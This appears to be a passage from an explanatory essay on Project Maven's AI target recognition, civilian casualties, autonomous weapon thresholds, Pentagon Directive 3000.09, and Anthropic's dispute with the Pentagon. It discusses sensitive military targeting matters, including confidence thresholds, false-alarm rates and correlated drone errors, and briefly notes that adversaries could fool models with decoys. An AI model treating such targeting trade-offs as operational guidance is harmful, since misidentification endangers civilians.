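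Maven might have contributed to both changes, by finding more targets and by marking the wrong ones. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These rule changes alone could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike.

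The date Maven arrived also doesn't reliably show when people used it. According to Kraus, the first users in Somalia soon stopped using the models and found them helpful only over time. Some of the 153 strikes must therefore have had no help from Maven, but nobody has published how many.

The casualty counts are also uncertain. Airwars works largely from local reports, and much of its information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. A change in how thoroughly researchers collected reports could alter the totals. The military's count was far lower. In February 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020).

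Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He acknowledges the other changes and does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The data support his conclusion, but they cannot show that AI increased the harm either. To separate Maven's effect from the effect of the looser rules, researchers would need to know which strikes began with a detection and compare them with other strikes under the same rules.

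### The case that AI saves lives

Defenders of Maven argue that people make terrible mistakes without it. In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike in which Maven played no part killed ten civilians. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another, who had seen Americans fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot". Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians.

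The argument has some force, because a model doesn't get tired, and one did mark the person in the bushes whom human screeners had overlooked. If that person had been a child near a target, the detection might have stopped a strike. But people had also missed the vehicle at Barisha, and detecting it led to an attack.

The Kabul claim is harder to accept as it stands. The Americans had seen the car they hit but mistook its driver for a militant. A model that marks cars would have marked this one correctly, but that would not have corrected their mistake. A model could have helped by drawing attention to children nearby, if it had recognised them in time and the crew had acted on the warning.

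*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study by the research organisation CNA, gives the defenders' case a more systematic basis. It analysed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how military action came to harm civilians. In one, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly forces. Software that compared the pilot's aim point with known friendly positions might have given a warning. The incidents show where AI could help, but they cannot show how often it would succeed or how many new mistakes it would introduce.

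A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same footage, including civilians and friendly forces, and show the model's detections to only one group. Both groups would work at the pace of a real operation. The researchers would count each group's wrongful approvals and the real targets it missed.

Records of past strikes show little about what human reviewers can correct. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, as saying in early 2024 that the military was using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The military later judged it "more likely than not" that one strike from that period had killed two civilians. A spokesperson asked whether that strike had relied on AI said the military had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted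 strike?* (2026).

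## What these limits mean for weapons that select their own targets

In the Maven Smart System, a person must approve a target before a detection can lead to a launch. Once somebody activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a mistake in recognition can lead straight to an attack.

The Pentagon classifies weapons as semi-autonomous or autonomous by who selects the target. Under its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. A guided rocket aimed at a tank that an officer approved in Maven is semi-autonomous. But a type of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone ordered to destroy any T-72 in a valley is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can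 stop it.

In practice, a system that needs an officer's approval can be close to a weapon that selects its own targets, because an officer who accepts one detection after another adds little to the model's choice. According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's early support for Ukraine as commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and said that "all this stuff will become automated". *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

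### Removing the reviewer

In the hypothetical area of 50 tanks and 950 other objects, a reviewer who rejected 90% of the model's 19 false alarms would let about 2 through. If enough autonomous weapons used the same model without a reviewer, they could attack all 19 misidentified objects.

The number of false alarms could be far higher in a real search. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false alarms. A weapon that selects its own targets needs a higher confidence threshold than a system whose detections are reviewed by people, because reviewers discard many of the mistakes.

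A stricter threshold spares more of the wrong objects but misses more real targets. The table compares three thresholds in the invented area, assuming 20 drones attack. Each drone carries one warhead, picks a different detection at random and always hits it.

| Threshold | Tanks marked | Other objects marked | Tanks the 20 drones hit | Other objects they hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42 | 95 | 6 | 14 |
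| Middle | 30 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| High | 15 | 2 | 15 | 2 |

With only 20 drones, the high threshold would destroy more tanks, because the drones would waste fewer warheads on lorries and sheds. With 200 drones, enough to attack everything the model marks, the commander has to choose between destroying more tanks and hitting fewer other objects. The low threshold would destroy 42 tanks and 95 other objects. The high one would destroy 15 tanks and 2 other objects, and leave 35 tanks able to fire back.

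Directive 3000.09 permits either choice in principle. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Inside Story's review of Manson's book points out that designers and users choose the settings on such weapons. Whoever sets the threshold decides in advance how many wrong attacks to accept for each tank destroyed.

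No confidence threshold can remove mistakes that score as highly as correct detections, such as those in the Air Force experiment, where the model was wrong with high confidence scores. A threshold also doesn't stop drones that run the same model from making the same mistake. If 20 drones each approach a fishing boat, and the model mistakes 2% of fishing boats for warships, an average of 0.4 drones will attack wrongly. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and the chance of three or more is under 1%. But if all the boats look alike and the light is the same, the drones will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, there is a 98% chance that none attacks and a 2% chance that all 20 do. The average error rate is 2% in both cases, so a test that reports only the average would not reveal the risk of all 20 attacking wrongly.

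### Maven's models on drones and boats

The Pentagon wants weapons that can select targets partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead, but Manson told Bateman that this would not work for drones launched from ships in a war over Taiwan.

The Biden administration's Replicator programme set out to develop cheap attack drones for such a war. Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon tried to equip them with the Maven models trained to recognise a Chinese destroyer. Officials demonstrated this ability to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in summer 2025. But the models recognised the destroyer only sometimes, and Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not worked on the drones. The accounts of the demonstration don't include the number of ferries or friendly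 ships the model would have wrongly marked.

Other problems had little to do with recognition. The models arrived late, and engineers found it hard to install them on many different kinds of drone. Some manufacturers preferred their own vision models, although Manson understands that those had been trained on much less data. When the Maven team tried to build a model for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol planes wiped their hard drives after every mission.

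Two further programmes aimed to build weapons that could find and attack targets on their own. Goalkeeper began as an aerial drone to defend the ship that launched it, and its developers then adapted it to attack enemy vessels. Whiplash added explosives and navigation software to jet skis, which American factories make in large numbers. The CIA took early versions of both to the war in Ukraine for testing. Manson found Whiplash in Navy budget documents but told The Wire China that the name had since disappeared, while a matching programme continued.

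It is unclear how close these weapons are to use. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book, Manson writes that at least two secret systems, one in the air and one on water, could find, select and kill targets on their own. They are intended for the defence of Taiwan and are probably Goalkeeper and Whiplash. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes her description of a drone that could "pick out its own moving maritime target". Yet in March 2026 she told Bateman that the two programmes "aren't quite there". A weapon may be able to select a target in a test long before it can do so reliably.

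Manson also describes a boat that accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it out to sea. It tipped the other boat's captain into the water and then headed towards him. The testers stopped and introduced new safety procedures. The table sorts this and the other failures by kind.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| A model recognised a Chinese destroyer only some of the time | Recognition |
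| Spray on a boat's only lens interrupted tracking | Sensor design |
| Models were hard to install on different drones | Software integration |
| Developers delivered the models late | Delivery |
| A boat switched into autonomous mode under tow | Control |
| A jet ski from the secret programme washed up in Turkey | Unknown, possibly control or communications |

A more accurate model would fix only the first problem. Several cameras on each boat would help with the second. An accuracy score on stored images doesn't measure any of the others, even though a boat that attacks its own side is dangerous however well it recognises ships.

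### Whether lower accuracy is tolerable at sea

People involved in these projects told Manson that the military would accept more risk at sea than in a city, because a missed shot at sea hits water rather than civilians. Manson told Bateman that commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, and that commanders would treat everything in a marked section of sea as hostile. A model would then only need to detect a vessel, not identify it.

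The argument is sound if other ships have left the area, because precision depends on what else is there. A declaration alone can't guarantee that they will leave. A model might mark 60% of enemy warships and 10% of other vessels. In a zone with 40 warships and 10 other vessels, it would mark 24 warships and 1 other vessel, for a precision of 96%. In the first hours of a war, the zone might instead hold 10 warships and 200 other vessels. The same model would then mark 6 warships and 20 other vessels, for a precision of 23%.

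It also covers only one kind of error. Mistaking a ferry for a warship is more dangerous to civilians than missing a warship, because a missed shot may well land in water.

Some neutral ships might stay because their engines had failed or their crews had not received the warning. Declaring a war zone does not by itself make them lawful targets. A weapon could not reliably avoid attacking them if its model detected only "a vessel". The model would have to distinguish types of ship, which Maven's models have not done reliably.

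Friendly warships would operate in the same waters, and an allied destroyer looks much more like a Chinese one than a fishing boat does. Ships can transmit signals that identify them to their own side, but the jamming that makes autonomous weapons attractive could block those signals and any order to call off an attack.

Survivors are the hardest case because a model could endanger them even when it identifies their ship correctly. The Second Geneva Convention protects shipwrecked sailors, but a model that cannot tell a wreck from an intact target, as Maven's could not in Ukraine, might label a burning destroyer as a destroyer while its crew was climbing into lifeboats. A second drone would then attack the ship, and most accuracy tests would count the detection as correct.

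Lower accuracy is therefore easiest to justify when a weapon operates for a short time in a small, recently checked area against ships that are still fighting, and much harder to justify when it operates across a busy strait.

### Whether machines will make fewer mistakes than people

"The machine can't be worse than a human," a key member of the Maven team told Manson, according to Kraus. One video offers limited support for this, because it shows a case in which a human analyst was slow. A shepherd walked into view just before an American drone strike, and the analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Besides detecting the man, an autonomous weapon would need to recognise that he was a civilian and hold its fire.

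Models may well become more accurate than soldiers on average, and may already have done so in some conditions, but an average can hide failure in rare conditions. For example, if 5% of the images in a test show snow, a model that is right about 99% of the clear images and 30% of the snowy ones would score 95.6% overall, while soldiers who are right about 90% of both would score 90%. In a winter war where every image showed snow, the model would make 70 mistakes per 100 images and the soldiers would make 10.

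An enemy can also create the rare conditions on purpose, with decoys or unusual paint. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians. For weapons that act alone, results for each kind of weather, terrain and target matter more than the overall score, and so does a reliable way to make the weapon hold fire in untested conditions.

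### What the Pentagon's rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit. Military leaders often say that there will always be a human in the loop, but Manson told Hendrix that this is not the policy. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the 2012 version of the directive. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

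The testing rules require a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. A model trained in the desert could therefore need new approval before use in a jungle, if officials judged the change substantial. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or drones are exempt, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive sets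 no minimum recall or precision, leaving officials to establish "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

Outsiders can't judge how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. In March 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A defence official said in August 2023 that the process had started but the details were classified. The Pentagon had disclosed little by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

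That month President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would keep the review process and require a way for operators to intervene. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The House version is less specific. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

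### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The Pentagon maintains that its existing policy is adequate, and it is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

Anthropic, whose Claude model the military used with Maven in Iran, considered large language models not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and wanted more testing, Manson told Bateman. The company did not oppose all work on autonomy, since it entered but did not win a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Its negotiations with the Pentagon were partly about the word "appropriate". Maven's scores for recognising tanks neither support nor refute Anthropic's objection, because it concerned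 language models.

Early in 2026, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 later barred companies from withdrawing models the military had already deployed, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

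In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

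Better test results might satisfy Anthropic, but they would not satisfy people who object to machines choosing whom to kill. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons politically unacceptable and "morally repugnant". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, wants a worldwide ban.

The UN had aimed for a ban by 2026, which Manson's book calls "a lost hope". Kraus, reviewing the book in July, noted that more than a decade of talks had not even produced an agreed definition of autonomy. According to Ethics Unwrapped's summary of the book, the United States has used the talks mainly to protect its lead in AI, while China has used them mainly to slow American progress.
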